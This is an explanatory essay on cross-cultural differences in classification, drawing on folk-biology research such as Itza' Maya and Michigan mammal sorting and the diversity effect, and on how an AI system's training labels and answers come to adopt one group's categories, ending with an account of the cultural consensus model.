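# Whose categories an AI should use when people classify things differently

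## What it means to disagree about categories

People differ in how they classify animals, illnesses, foods, insults and many other things. Anthropologists and psychologists have documented these differences for decades, and since 1986 some of them have used statistical models that estimate a group's shared answers from how often its members agree. An AI system that learns from people's classifications or answers their questions has to use some classification too, so its builders have to decide whose categories it uses when people differ.

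Two people can know the same facts about whales and still disagree about whether a whale is a fish. Both may know that whales breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals, and that a dolphin is shaped much like a tuna. One concludes that a whale is a mammal and so not a fish. The other uses "fish" for any vertebrate that lives in the water, and concludes that a whale is both. Learning more about whale anatomy would not settle their disagreement. The philosopher Dupré reports in *Are Whales Fish?* that he once argued in print that whales were fish, and later gave up the claim. He had learned nothing new about whales, but he had come to think that if nearly all educated speakers refuse to call a whale a fish, then it isn't one. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, accepts the genealogy but still counts dolphins as fish because they swim, in remarks that the forum post *Reply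 to Nate Soares on Dolphins* sets out to rebut. In nineteenth-century New York, a long legal battle was about whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil.

Biology classifies whales as mammals, but it doesn't settle whether they are also fish. Dupré points out that the dictionary's "scientific" definition of a fish, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, wrongly excludes some tuna, which keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, thinks this is a bad argument, since biologists no longer expect the members of a group to share a set of defining traits, but he reaches the same conclusion with a better one. Modern biologists mostly define their larger groups as an ancestor and all its descendants. The everyday category of fish is not such a group, because it leaves out the land vertebrates, which descend from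 the same ancestor.

### Category, concept, scheme

A category is a set of things that someone treats as belonging together. A concept is the knowledge, examples and associations a person uses to decide what belongs in the set, such as counting a herring as a fish but not a crab. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, notes that people differ both in what they take to define a concept and in which things they put under it. Two people can therefore agree about which animals on a list are fish and still have different concepts of fish. They won't discover the difference until they consider an unusual animal that they classify differently.

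A conceptual scheme is the set of categories, and relations among them, that a person or group uses to sort some part of the world. One kind is a folk taxonomy, an everyday classification of living things into nested categories. For example, a white oak is a kind of oak, and an oak is a kind of tree. Such schemes do not match exactly across languages. According to *Value ika*, an entry in the Austronesian Comparative Dictionary based on a 1959 source, the Tongan word *ika* covers fish, turtles and whales, but not eels, cuttlefish or jellyfish. Translating *ika* as "fish" therefore wrongly includes eels and excludes turtles and whales.

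### Why two people give different answers

When two people classify things differently, sometimes one of them is mistaken. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) describe a classic finding that young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. Rane and colleagues attribute this to a missing concept of volume. The child is still mistaken, because the child and the adult are answering the same question, how much liquid there is, and pouring the contents of each glass into identical containers will show who is right. The proper response is to teach the child, and a measuring device should not give the child's answer equal weight.

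The Kalam of Papua New Guinea do not count the cassowary, a large flightless bird, as *yakt*, their category for birds. *From naturalness to materiality*, drawing on a classic study by Bulmer, explains that Kalam practice places the cassowary closer to humans than to birds. Killing one is spiritually akin to killing a person. The hunter must use a blunt weapon and spill no blood, and must afterwards observe rituals such as keeping away from certain crops. A Kalam hunter has presumably seen the feathers a zoologist would point to, but the two use different classification schemes. It is sensible to learn which animals *yakt* covers and translate it accordingly, because treating it as "bird" with an error in it would lose what a hunter learns from the word.

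People also classify things differently because they have different purposes. Taylor imagines a school photographer who sorts the children by height and a school cook who sorts them by diet. Anita and Polly both eat meat, but Anita is short and Polly is tall, so the cook puts them in the same group and the photographer puts them in different ones. Neither grouping needs to be corrected or translated, so one only has to ask what the sorting is for.

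Schemes and purposes can't be cleanly separated, since the Kalam grouping serves purposes too. A rough test is whether the difference disappears once the purpose is stated. If someone asked the cook to line the children up for a photograph, he would sort them by height without complaint. A Kalam hunter might agree to put all the feathered animals in one pile and still not call the cassowary *yakt*.

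A yes-or-no answer does not show the reason behind it. "Yes, a whale is a fish" could come from someone who thinks whales have gills, from a Tongan speaker with *ika* in mind, or from a harbour official counting everything that boats bring in. People may not point out the difference because, as Durstewitz reports from earlier research, they are largely unaware that others mean something different by the same word.

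Some classifications are better than others, even when each is judged by its purpose. Taylor proposes two tests. A classification fails if it does not serve the interest it is meant for, or if a rival serves that interest better. Astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets to predict people's lives, and their classification fails the first test because no grouping of celestial bodies predicts people's lives. Sorting cancers by organ of origin would fail the second if sorting them by molecular profile turned out to guide treatment better. Taylor also argues that "fish" fails whether or not it includes whales. He says that people excluded whales to match a scientific discovery that nobody had made, and that whalers, who once included them, needed to know about whales but had no use for a category that also included herring. His evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. He concedes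 that he has not looked at every use, and fishmongers and tax collectors are obvious cases to check. The tests are still useful because they allow for a whole scheme to be wrong by its own standard.

### Where an AI system takes on a scheme

Much of machine learning relies on annotators, people who label the data used to train or test AI systems. Several annotators often label the same item, and when they disagree, developers commonly keep the most frequent answer, the majority label, and discard the others. Suppose three out of five annotators mark a photograph of a whale "not a fish". The dataset then records only that answer, so a model trained on it doesn't learn from the other two. The dataset also doesn't show whether those two annotators pressed the wrong key or were using a different classification scheme, such as one with the category *ika*, which includes whales.

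Developers also shape chat systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a system's outputs and developers train it to produce more like those ranked high. Rane and colleagues observe that this shapes behaviour, but that nobody knows quite how it affects a system's concepts. In a study that offers a hint, Durstewitz asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 sensitive concepts, including gender, addiction and suicide. He repeated each request 20 times and compared the answers with people's. For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were on average closer to any given person's than people's answers were to one another's. The model's answers also varied less than people's on all 25. Durstewitz suggests human feedback as a plausible cause but did not test it. Some narrowness was to be expected because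 the 20 answers came from one model rather than 20 people, and word association is a loose guide to how anyone classifies. Still, a popular system gives that same narrow range of answers to everyone who uses it.

The wording of an answer also reflects a classification scheme. "No, a whale is a mammal" sounds like plain information, but it favours one scheme over another. The choice is harder to spot when the request is vaguer. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a poster to be made more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The requester has in mind bold shapes and very little text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings are fair, but the system usually doesn't state its own. The requester has to guess from the result how the system read the request, and a follow-up such as "make it less childish"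 may change the wrong thing.

Finally, some systems enforce rules. A filter that deletes insults, or a customs program that taxes fish oil, applies its categories to people who may not share them. A reader can ignore an answer about whales that they dislike, but a merchant whose whale oil is classified as fish oil has to pay the tax.

### Concepts before values

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly been about values. Rane and colleagues argue that concepts have to come first, because people use concepts to state and apply their values. A system that values the safety of pedestrians will protect only what it takes to be a pedestrian. They give the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and say its software had no concept of a pedestrian doing that. They also describe an image classifier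 that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Fluent language doesn't prove that a system shares people's concepts either. For this point they cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and the speaker's behaviour fits all of these.

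*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, formalizes the argument using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what a person wants from what they do. The standard version assumes that the person plans with a true picture T of what leads to what, and computes P(R | ζ), the probability that the person is pursuing rewards R given the observed path ζ. The paper instead computes P(R, T̃ | ζ), estimating the rewards together with T̃, the simplified picture the person may be using.

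In one example, Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard, but she doesn't know that the building leading to it is unlocked, so she goes to a fast food place instead. An observer using the standard method concludes that she likes the fast food place better. The observer's loss from ignoring T̃ is at most proportional to the largest gap between T and T̃, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. This limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1. In simulated mazes with the same layout as Alice's problem, the standard method confidently drew the wrong conclusion, while the joint method drew the right one. This was the hardest of four cases for human participants, and 70 of 100 got it right, compared with 98 or 99 in the other three.

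The experiment is small, and the researchers told the joint method in advance which simplification to look for. A more serious limit for anyone interested in categories is that everyone in the paper's examples is missing a fact, including Alice, the driver who has not seen a car in the blind spot, and the surgeon who does not realise that a tool is still inside the patient. Each example has a true T, and the person's picture falls short of it. The mathematics covers people who are mistaken or have overlooked something, but the Kalam hunter and the zoologist may know the same things about the cassowary. It does not cover their disagreement, because neither one's scheme is the true T from which the other departs.

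The 2024 paper by Rane and colleagues has a similar gap. It proposes holding a system to the understanding expected of "a reasonable human agent" but does not say which human. Rane and colleagues think it is easier to align people with one another than with machines because people already share much of how they see the world, though they acknowledge that people vary. They suppose that most adults picture a red, sweet apple, that many think of a green one, and that someone from a region without apples may lack the shared idea altogether. Their remedy is conversation, in which people adjust to each other as they go. That suits a system talking to one person, but it does not help developers who must choose a single label for a training set or one rule for a whole country.

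Their premise has some support. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a few examples are usually enough to convey "avocado" to someone who has never seen one, and that a concept becomes hard to explain only where experience is not shared, as with horses in a place that has none. In the whale dispute, each side can explain its use of "fish" in a sentence, and the other will understand it. They still disagree about which use to adopt, and an AI system that had learned both would face the same choice.

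### The candidate answers

The simplest approach is to use one scheme for everybody, most likely the majority's. A system built this way would tell every user that a whale is not a fish. That is right for present-day English, if Dupré is correct, but wrong for *ika*.

Another option is to defer to experts. This works well for "mammal" but is awkward for "fish". Taylor holds that biologists have no such category, while a letter to the editors of Inference describes evolutionary biologists who want "fish" to name an entire line of descent, which would make whales and humans fish. Experts may also use several schemes. The bears of Alaska's ABC islands descend from female polar bears and male brown bears, and can mate with both. Biologists who define a species by interbreeding put all three in one species, while those who define it by way of life group the island bears with brown bears only.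 Taylor cites two lists of species concepts, each with 32 entries.

A system could instead use each group's or each user's categories, for example by counting whales as fish when a question is in Tongan. It would then have to know whose categories to use, and it cannot always tell that from the language of the question.

The remaining option is to keep several schemes and say which one an answer uses. Dupré's suggestion that children might learn to call whales "mammalian fish" is an example. This is easier in conversation than in enforcement. A customs program can explain both senses of "fish" to a merchant, but it still has to decide whether to tax his whale oil.

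## How folk taxonomies vary, and how the question shapes the answer

The Kalam hunter and the zoologist disagree about the cassowary, but both sort animals into groups within larger groups. People in every culture seem to do this with plants and animals. They also keep groups at the same level separate, so that nothing is both an oak and a pine. The anthropologist Brent Berlin gave the levels their standard names, and *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998) describes them. The top level is the kingdom (plant or animal), followed by life forms such as tree, bird and fish, and then generic species such as oak, robin and shark. People divide some generic species into folk-specifics such as white oak, and occasionally divide those into varietals such as swamp white oak.

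Berlin and Atran call each level a rank, meaning that the categories at that level have more in common than their position in a hierarchy. Termites, pigs and lemon trees, for example, are all generic species. People expect the members of each to breed with one another and to share a hidden nature that makes them grow and behave as they do, even if they have no idea what that nature is. Chairs and cars also sit at the same level, chairs under furniture and cars under vehicles, but knowing this doesn't teach anyone anything about either.

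Atran holds that the ranks are universal but the groups filling them vary. For example, American students put bats under mammals, while the Itza' Maya of Guatemala put them under birds. Some generic species belong to no life form. These are often of special cultural interest, such as maize for the Maya and the cassowary for the Kalam. People also have special-purpose classifications, such as edible and inedible, but Atran's claim is about the general-purpose classification they use to guess what an unfamiliar plant or animal will be like.

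### Is the basic group "oak" or "tree"?

On this account, generic species are the core of a folk taxonomy. They far outnumber the groups at other ranks, usually have simple names, and often match a scientific genus or species. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch expected to find the same core among American students, but they did best with tree and fish, not maple and trout, on tasks such as listing the features that members of a category share. In another study, American students on a nature walk had no name more specific than "tree" for 75% of the species they saw.

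Atran, the psychologist Douglas Medin and other colleagues instead asked how far people would extend a property from one group of living things to a larger one. They told 12 Itza' and 21 people from Michigan that every member of a group had some property, such as susceptibility to an invented disease, and asked whether all, a few or no members of a larger group would have it too. Both the Itza' and the Michigan participants readily extended a property from red squirrels to squirrels, but they were much less willing to extend it from squirrels to mammals. In both places, willingness dropped just above the generic species, which is the level of "squirrel".

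The same person's taxonomy seems to centre on "tree" in a naming task and on "elm" in a reasoning task. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) explains this mismatch as a gap between knowledge and expectation. Americans know more about trees in general than about elms, but they still expect elms to have important properties of their own, perhaps because the language has a separate name for them.

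The way researchers count categories also affects what they find. In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, Boster recounts that in 1966 Berlin, Breedlove and Raven compared 200 plant categories of the Tzeltal, a Maya people of Mexico, with botanical species. They counted any category that the Tzeltal did not divide further. Only 34% matched a single species, while 41% covered several species and 25% covered only part of one. They concluded that Tzeltal categories did not correspond to species in any predictable way, but later reversed this conclusion.

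By 1973 they were using essentially the same data to argue for universal principles, but with a different unit of analysis. Someone who distinguishes sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn has three undivided categories for one species, but if the unit is the generic category, corn matches the botanical species exactly.

Boster considers the later scheme an advance, but he lists several problems with it. It assigns ranks partly by the form of names, so "dog" would be a life form like "bird", because hounds and terriers have simple names and come in further kinds. The groups also do not always nest. A scrub oak is an oak, and an oak is a tree, but a scrub oak is a shrub. The named ranks also leave out most of what people know about resemblance. If a language had 512 generic species and its speakers grouped them in a tree that splits in two at every branch, there would be 511 larger groupings, yet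 languages typically name ten life forms at most. People can share all of Berlin's ranks and still disagree about which animals are most alike.

### Mammals in Guatemala and Michigan

In 1997 López, Atran and colleagues published a comparison of how Itza' Maya elders and University of Michigan undergraduates classify mammals. The Itza' live in the Petén rainforest, where they farm, hunt and tend useful trees. The researchers gave each participant cards with the names of the local mammals and asked them to group the ones that "go together by nature". Participants then merged their piles into larger ones for as long as they wished, went back to their first piles, and split those as far as they would go. This produced a taxonomy for each person, in which the distance between two animals depends on how early they were in the same pile. Most of the Itza' could not read and used the cards as reminders,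 but their results did not differ significantly from those of the Itza' who could read.

Twelve people in each place were enough to identify a shared taxonomy, because the individual taxonomies within each group were so similar. The researchers averaged the taxonomies within each group, then compared the two averages with each other and with a classical evolutionary taxonomy, which reflects both anatomy and descent.

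All three agreed substantially. The folk taxonomies matched science best at around the level of the scientific family, such as the cat or dog family. The students had studied biology at school, but Atran reports that their taxonomy was no more accurate by scientific standards than the Itza' taxonomy. The two groups also departed from science in some of the same ways. Both put cats and dogs together as large predators, although dogs are more closely related to weasels and raccoons. Both put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, which it resembles, although it is the only marsupial in either place.

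Students sorted almost entirely by body form, mostly by size, while many Itza' groupings reflected where and how an animal lives. The Itza' put monkeys together with kinkajous and other climbers, and they kept the otter apart as the only aquatic mammal, where a zoologist would put it with the weasels. They also placed foxes nearer to cats than to dogs. They had noticed that a fox has a dog's snout and paws and mates like a dog, but they gave more weight to its size and how it hunts.

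The climbing group might have been an artifact of card sorting, so the researchers looked for it another way. They asked the Itza' which plants were most important for the forest to live, and then which animals had most to do with each plant. The same group appeared in the answers, even though the researchers never asked how the animals were related to one another.

Asking only whether a bat is a mammal exaggerates the difference between the students and the Itza' elders. A student would say yes and an elder would say no, but the Itza' also see that bats resemble small rodents, and the students, having learned that bats are mammals, put them next to rats. Bats are no closer to rats than to cats in evolutionary terms. Atran concludes that science lessons had mainly changed the label, and that the students paid little attention to the relationships behind it.

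### A disease that affects wolves and deer

The researchers then asked people to use their taxonomies. They relied on a model of inductive reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues had published in 1990. Suppose a disease affects the animals in a set P, and the question is whether it affects a whole category C, such as all mammals. According to the model, confidence rises with coverage:

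coverage(P, C) = the average, over every animal c in C, of the greatest similarity between c and any animal in P

Wolves and coyotes resemble much the same animals, so adding coyotes to wolves hardly raises the average. Deer resemble animals that wolves do not, so wolves and deer together cover more of the category. The model therefore predicts that people will expect a disease found in wolves and deer to be more widespread than one found in wolves and coyotes. Psychologists call this the diversity effect and had found it repeatedly in American students.

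Participants heard about two diseases on an island, each found in a pair of mammals, and chose the one that all the other mammals there were more likely to have. The researchers built the pairs from each group's own sorting of the animals, so "diverse" meant diverse by that group's standards. Coley and colleagues report that Michigan students chose the disease of the more diverse pair 96% of the time. The Itza' chose it 35% of the time, reliably less often than chance.

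The Itza' behaved as the students did on problems that tested the model's other predictions, such as whether a disease spreads more readily between similar animals. An unwillingness to reason about imaginary diseases therefore can't explain the gap. When asked how they would check several bags of corn before buying, the Itza' preferred to see one cob from each of two bags over two cobs from the same bag. Coley and colleagues admit that people may not choose among bags in the same way they choose among kinds of animal, but the result does rule out a general failure to see why a varied sample is useful.

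The Itza' explained their choices by how diseases move through a forest. One woman, choosing between a disease of rats and pocket mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels, picked the rats and mice. She said tapirs and squirrels have so little to do with each other that something like a bat must have bitten both, while rats and mice are close companions and would share a disease without one. Another participant used the same sort of knowledge to reach the opposite conclusion, reasoning that rats and pocket mice live only where there is corn, so other animals would not catch their disease. That answer counts as a diversity choice and agrees with the Michigan students', but the reason behind it has nothing to do with coverage.

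Coley and colleagues stress that these problems have no obviously correct answer. The model describes what American students tend to do, and real diseases depend on contact as well as biological resemblance. Scoring the diverse pair as correct would mark 65% of the Itza' answers wrong and give no credit for the second participant's knowledge of where mice live.

### What the tree experts added

Itza' elders differ from Michigan students in language, age, schooling, livelihood and much else, and any of these might explain the gap. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran describe a way to narrow the possibilities, which they call triangulation. Researchers add a third group that resembles the first in some respects and the second in others, and see which of the two it behaves like. Medin and Atran chose American tree experts, who share the students' language and country but, like the Itza', know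 a great deal about the things being classified.

The experts came from the Chicago area and had worked with trees for at least ten years. A typical problem said that one disease affected eastern white pine and weeping willow, and that another affected white birch and river birch. Which would affect more other kinds of tree? The diversity effect favours the disease of the pine and the willow. Coley and colleagues found large differences between occupations:

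| Group | Asked about | Chose the more diverse pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan undergraduates | mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | trees | 71% |
| Itza' Maya | mammals | 35% |
| Parks maintenance workers | trees | 27% |

Nearly all the maintenance workers chose the birches. They often pointed out that birches catch diseases easily and that cities plant many of them, so a birch disease would have plenty of chances to spread. Some said that disease passes more readily from a big tree to a small one than the reverse, as the Itza' had said of palms.

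A simple contrast between Maya and American thinking does not explain this result. Nor does a simple contrast between experts and novices, since taxonomists know a great deal about trees and mostly chose the diverse pair. Schooling does not seem to be the cause either, because experts with and without college degrees did not differ reliably. Coley and colleagues suggest that how people acquire their knowledge matters. Taxonomists and landscapers probably learned more through formal study, and maintenance workers more on the job. This explanation is a guess, and the comparison is loose, because the students answered about mammals and the experts about trees. Even so, it shows that an apparent difference between two cultures may instead reflect whether people learned about living things by looking after them or by reading about them.

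Expertise brings some people's categories closer to the scientific taxonomy. Medin and Atran describe a study in which Itza', American bird watchers and American novices sorted pictures of 104 birds from Guatemala and 104 from around Chicago. For the Guatemalan birds, the average correlation between people's sortings and the scientific taxonomy was 0.70 for the bird watchers, 0.61 for the Itza' and 0.34 for the novices. The Itza' could not name the Chicago birds, but their sortings still matched the scientific taxonomy slightly better than the American novices' did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.38.

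Other experts depart from scientific taxonomy. When Medin, Lynch and colleagues asked tree experts to sort trees in 1997, the landscapers grouped them by their use in landscaping, while the taxonomists followed botanical classification. In 2003, Shafto and Coley found that commercial fishermen grouped sea creatures partly by ecology and expected a new disease to spread along the food chain. A developer who hires experts to label data therefore gets the categories of their trade, which may differ from a scientist's.

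The novices' poor scores also bear on an older dispute about whether nature's groups are obvious. Boster asked American undergraduates who knew nothing about South American birds to sort specimens, and their groupings agreed considerably with those of scientists and of two Amazonian peoples. He concluded that people can recognise the natural order without training. Medin and Atran think their novices' scores show that this order is much less obvious, though they allow that the pictures may have caused the poor results. Boster's results suggest that the answer depends on the birds, since agreement was stronger for hawks, toucans and woodpeckers than for songbirds, which evolved more recently and are harder to tell apart.

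### The horse and the tapir

The Itza' almost appeared to have no shared taxonomy. In pilot studies, the researchers gave them a translation of the usual instruction for American participants, which was to group the animals that were most "similar" or "alike". The Itza' disagreed with one another, and their reasons seemed to conflict. One reason for grouping horses with cows rather than with tapirs was that tapirs don't carry loads, while one reason for grouping tapirs with cows rather than with horses was that people don't eat horses at festivals.

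The Itza' names for animals suggested another way of sorting them. Before the Spanish arrived, the tapir was the only local member of the odd-toed hoofed mammals, the order that includes horses. Sixteenth-century Itza' identified the horse as a kind of tapir, and their descendants still call the horse *tzimin* and the tapir *tzimin-che'*, or "forest *tzimin*". Yet the two differ in practical ways. The horse is a domestic land animal that the Itza' do not eat, while the tapir is a wild animal that spends much of its time in water and that they do eat. In interviews the Itza' described the two as "companions by nature". When the researchers asked which animals "go together by nature", they got the coherent taxonomy that López and colleagues reported. American students gave much the same answers to both wordings.

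The researchers changed the question and judged the second wording better partly because it produced taxonomies like those found elsewhere, which weakens the study as evidence that such taxonomies are universal. But the shared name for horse and tapir predates the experiment by centuries, and the climbing animals came up in the forest-plant interviews without any instruction to sort. The "go together" wording therefore probably did elicit categories people already had. The first answers weren't necessarily mistakes, though. Sorting by use is a sensible way to answer "which are similar?", and people who do so disagree because the question doesn't say in what respect. The American students may have agreed only because they all assumed the same kind of similarity.

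### What each kind of task can miss

Anthropologists commonly begin with free listing, asking people to name all the members of a category they can think of and noting which names come up most often. The method is quick and uses the informants' own words. But people forget to mention things they know well, and they can list things they know almost nothing about. Boster cites Gatewood's finding that American college students could name maples, oaks and elms as kinds of tree but very often could not identify one.

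Direct questions, such as "Is a pine a kind of evergreen?", make it easy to build a taxonomy that nobody has in mind. An informant may agree that white pines are pines, that pines are evergreens and that evergreens are trees, yet never have thought of the whole chain. The anthropologist Randall pointed out that one can get someone to say that worms eat humans, that humans eat chickens and that chickens eat worms, without showing that the person has any concept of a food chain.

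Pile sorting, the method López and colleagues used, recovers far more structure than direct questions do, including groups that have no name, but it does not show why people group things as they do. Boster imagines three people who each pick out a gull as the odd one among a gull, a jay and a cardinal, one because of its webbed feet, another because of its long beak, and the third because it has no crest. They agree because these features tend to occur together in birds, and a researcher who saw only the piles would think they had sorted in the same way. To test whether real sorters used the same features, Boster and D'Andrade took 16 measurements of size and colour from bird specimens and worked out which ones best explained each group's piles. Students, scientists and Amazonian informants relied on much the same features. López and colleagues used a simpler check and asked people for their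 reasons.

In a triad test, the researcher shows people three things at a time and asks which is most different from the other two. This forces a clear choice, but the number of triads grows quickly with the number of items. Eight items give 56 triads, and the 104 Guatemalan birds would have given 182,104. Adding a single word can also change the answers. Romney and D'Andrade gave triads of male kinship terms to 116 high-school students in 1964. For "grandfather", "father" and "grandson", most English speakers pick "father" as the odd one out, because a grandfather and a grandson stand at opposite ends of the same relationship. Boster points out that with "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson", most pick the grandson. The extra word makes them think of three particular people, two of whom are grown men.

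In research on colour terms, the results also depended on what people were asked and how the colours were shown. People who speak the same language disagree a lot about where red ends and orange begins, but they agree much more about which shade is the best example of red. In 1969 Berlin and Kay compared 20 languages by their best examples and found a common pattern that earlier scholars had missed. Showing people all the colours at once in an ordered chart also encouraged them to mark out neat blocks of neighbouring shades, so in a later survey of 111 languages, people saw 330 colour chips one at a time in random order.

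### Whom to ask

López and colleagues chose elders who spoke Itza' instead of drawing a random sample. About half of the roughly 1,800 inhabitants of San José, the main Itza' settlement, identify as Itza', but only the older adults speak the language. Younger people who had grown up speaking Spanish might have taken on other ideas, so a random sample could have hidden the contrast the researchers were looking for.

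Medin and Atran defend the choice by treating culture as a distribution of ideas, some widespread in a group and others rare, rather than a fixed set of rules that all its members share. On this view, disagreement within a group is information about how ideas spread, and researchers should study it instead of averaging it away. Culture is also not an explanation in itself, since saying that the Itza' reason differently because they are Itza' explains nothing. Researchers have to ask who holds an idea, how they acquired it and what they do with it. They argue that a random sample is needed only to estimate how common something is in a whole population, which they think is rarely the point of a cultural comparison.

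Their sampling fits awkwardly with this view. If a culture is a distribution, a study of its most traditional members describes one end of it. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a different scheme exists, but not how many people use it, and someone building an AI system usually needs to know both. A system that answered every Itza' user as a 70-year-old hunter would be wrong about many of them, even if it represented the elders accurately.

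The usual alternative, asking whoever is easiest to reach, has its own bias. In psychology that has mostly meant American undergraduates, and Medin and Atran argue that these students are the unusual group when it comes to nature. When researchers showed Northwestern University students the names of 80 trees, more than 90% had heard of birch and maple, but fewer than half had heard of alder, hackberry or linden, all common near the campus. Bird watchers, tree experts, the Itza', and both Menominee and non-Menominee fishermen in Wisconsin judge how good an example of its kind a plant or animal is by comparing it with an ideal. For the Itza', the truest mammals include the jaguar and the tapir. For the undergraduates, the best predictor of a tree's typicality rating was how often its name appears in print.

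### Writing labelling instructions

Instructions for annotators often use words as open to interpretation as "similar". An annotator asked to mark offensive comments may consider whether a comment offends them, would offend its target, or breaks a rule, so two annotators with the same view of a comment may label it differently. Low agreement in such a task is weak evidence that annotators are careless or that their group has no shared scheme. If the researchers in Guatemala had stopped after their first instruction, they would have concluded that the Itza' had no shared scheme. Before discarding a group's labels, a developer should try another wording and ask some group members to explain their answers.

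High agreement can mislead too. American students answered both sorting questions alike, so testing only them would never have revealed that "similar" was ambiguous. It makes sense to try out instructions first on the people least like their author. Medin and Atran found that instructions developed with unfamiliar populations usually worked with American students, whereas instructions written for students often failed elsewhere. Translation alone does not solve the problem, because the confusion arose even though "similar" had been translated accurately.

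Basing the instruction to annotators on the intended use is safer than revising the wording until the labels look right, which can erase the difference a developer hoped to record. A program that recommends pack animals should group horses with cows, as the Itza' who sorted by loads did, while one that predicts which animals share inherited diseases should group horses with tapirs. If the instruction states the use, annotators have less to guess, and those who still disagree are more likely to have different schemes for classifying animals.

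A dataset should come with the exact instruction in each language, the way the items appeared on the screen, and a description of the annotators. That description should include their work as well as their nationality, since a landscaper and a parks worker from the same city may classify the same tree differently. It also helps to collect a short reason for a sample of the labels, particularly where annotators agree, because they may agree for different reasons. Without a recorded reason, the answer from the Itza' participant who thought that mice stay near the corn would look the same as a Michigan undergraduate's.

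## Estimating the shared answers and each person's knowledge together

Suppose a teacher has lost the answer key to a test and doesn't know the subject well enough to write a new one. She could copy the best students' answers, but she can't tell who the best students are without the key. An anthropologist who asks thirty people about plants and gets conflicting answers has the same problem. He doesn't know which answers belong to the group's scheme, or which informants know it best.

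Romney, Weller and Batchelder, in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), showed how to estimate the shared answers and each informant's knowledge from the informants' answers alone. Their method, the cultural consensus model, uses the fact that people who know the answers to a test agree with one another, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. Tennis players, for example, agree more about the rules of tennis than people who have never played. An informant who often agrees with the others therefore probably knows a lot, and an answer that such informants give is probably the group's answer.

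Anthropologists were then arguing about a 1983 book in which Derek Freeman attacked Margaret Mead's famous account of Samoa. The two ethnographers had described the same culture very differently, and it was hard to say which to believe. Romney and colleagues wanted to check such conclusions in a way that depended less on the ethnographer's impressions.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that all the informants share a single answer key, though some may know more of it than others. If half the informants classified sea animals by the English word "fish" and the other half by the Tongan *ika*, the model would not apply.

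The model also assumes that informants answer independently, so that two of them agree more often than chance would predict only because both know something about the key. If two students copy from each other, their answers will match even where both are wrong, and the model will overestimate their knowledge. Annotators who get their answers from the same chatbot would cause the same problem.

The last assumption is that all the questions are equally hard, so an informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to each. Romney and colleagues admit that this is probably often false. In their simulations, though, fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm, as long as the people who did better on some questions also did better on the rest.

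The basic formulas also work only if people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the options. If two people know nothing and answer "true" to everything, their answers match on every question, so the formulas give both of them perfect competence. Romney and colleagues suggest a second calculation for cases where researchers suspect such habits. It uses covariance, a measure of how two people's answers vary together, which a general lean towards "true" does not affect.

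### From matching answers to competence

An informant's competence, D, is the probability that she knows the group's answer to a question and does not have to guess. Let L be the number of answers to choose from. She gives the group's answer either because she knows it, with probability D, or because she doesn't know it but guesses it, with probability (1 − D)/L. So

chance of a right answer = D + (1 − D)/L

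For example, a person with a competence of 0.7 who chooses among five options will be right 76% of the time, because she knows the answer 70% of the time and guesses it correctly another 6%.

If the teacher still had the key, she could count the proportion T of questions that a student got right and solve this formula for D. This gives D = (LT − 1)/(L − 1), the usual correction for guessing in aptitude tests. Without the key she can't find T, but she can count how often two students give the same answer.

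Two students, i and j, can match in the following ways:

- Both know the answer, with probability DᵢDⱼ.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L.
- Neither knows it and both make the same guess, right or wrong, with probability (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L.

Most of the terms cancel when added together, which leaves

chance of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

This is the formula for a right answer with the product DᵢDⱼ in place of D, so the same correction works. If M is the proportion of questions on which the two students match, then

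DᵢDⱼ is approximately (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

The teacher now has an estimate of the product of two students' competences, but not of either one. A product of 0.16 could come from competences of 0.8 and 0.2, or from two of 0.4. Adding a third student lets the teacher estimate each competence separately, because three students form three pairs. If P₁₂ is the estimated product for students 1 and 2, and so on, then the estimate of student 1's competence, D₁, is the square root of P₁₂ × P₁₃ / P₂₃.

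Ten students form 45 pairs, which gives the teacher 45 equations, more than are needed to find ten competences. No set of competences will satisfy all the equations exactly, because chance affects every match rate. Romney and colleagues therefore put the corrected match rates in a table, the agreement matrix, and use factor analysis to find the competences whose pairwise products come closest to it overall. Factor analysis is a standard technique for explaining many correlations by a few hidden quantities, and they allow only one hidden quantity, knowledge of the key.

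### From competence to the answers

Once the teacher has estimated the students' competences, she can work out the answer key with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Romney and colleagues illustrate this with one true-false question and two informants, with competences of 0.8 and 0.2. Because informants guess when they don't know the answer, the better one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If the answer is "true", both will say "true" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the answer is "false", both will wrongly say "true" with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The teacher initially considers the two answers equally likely, so if both informants say "true", the probability that the answer is "true" rises from 0.5 to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93.

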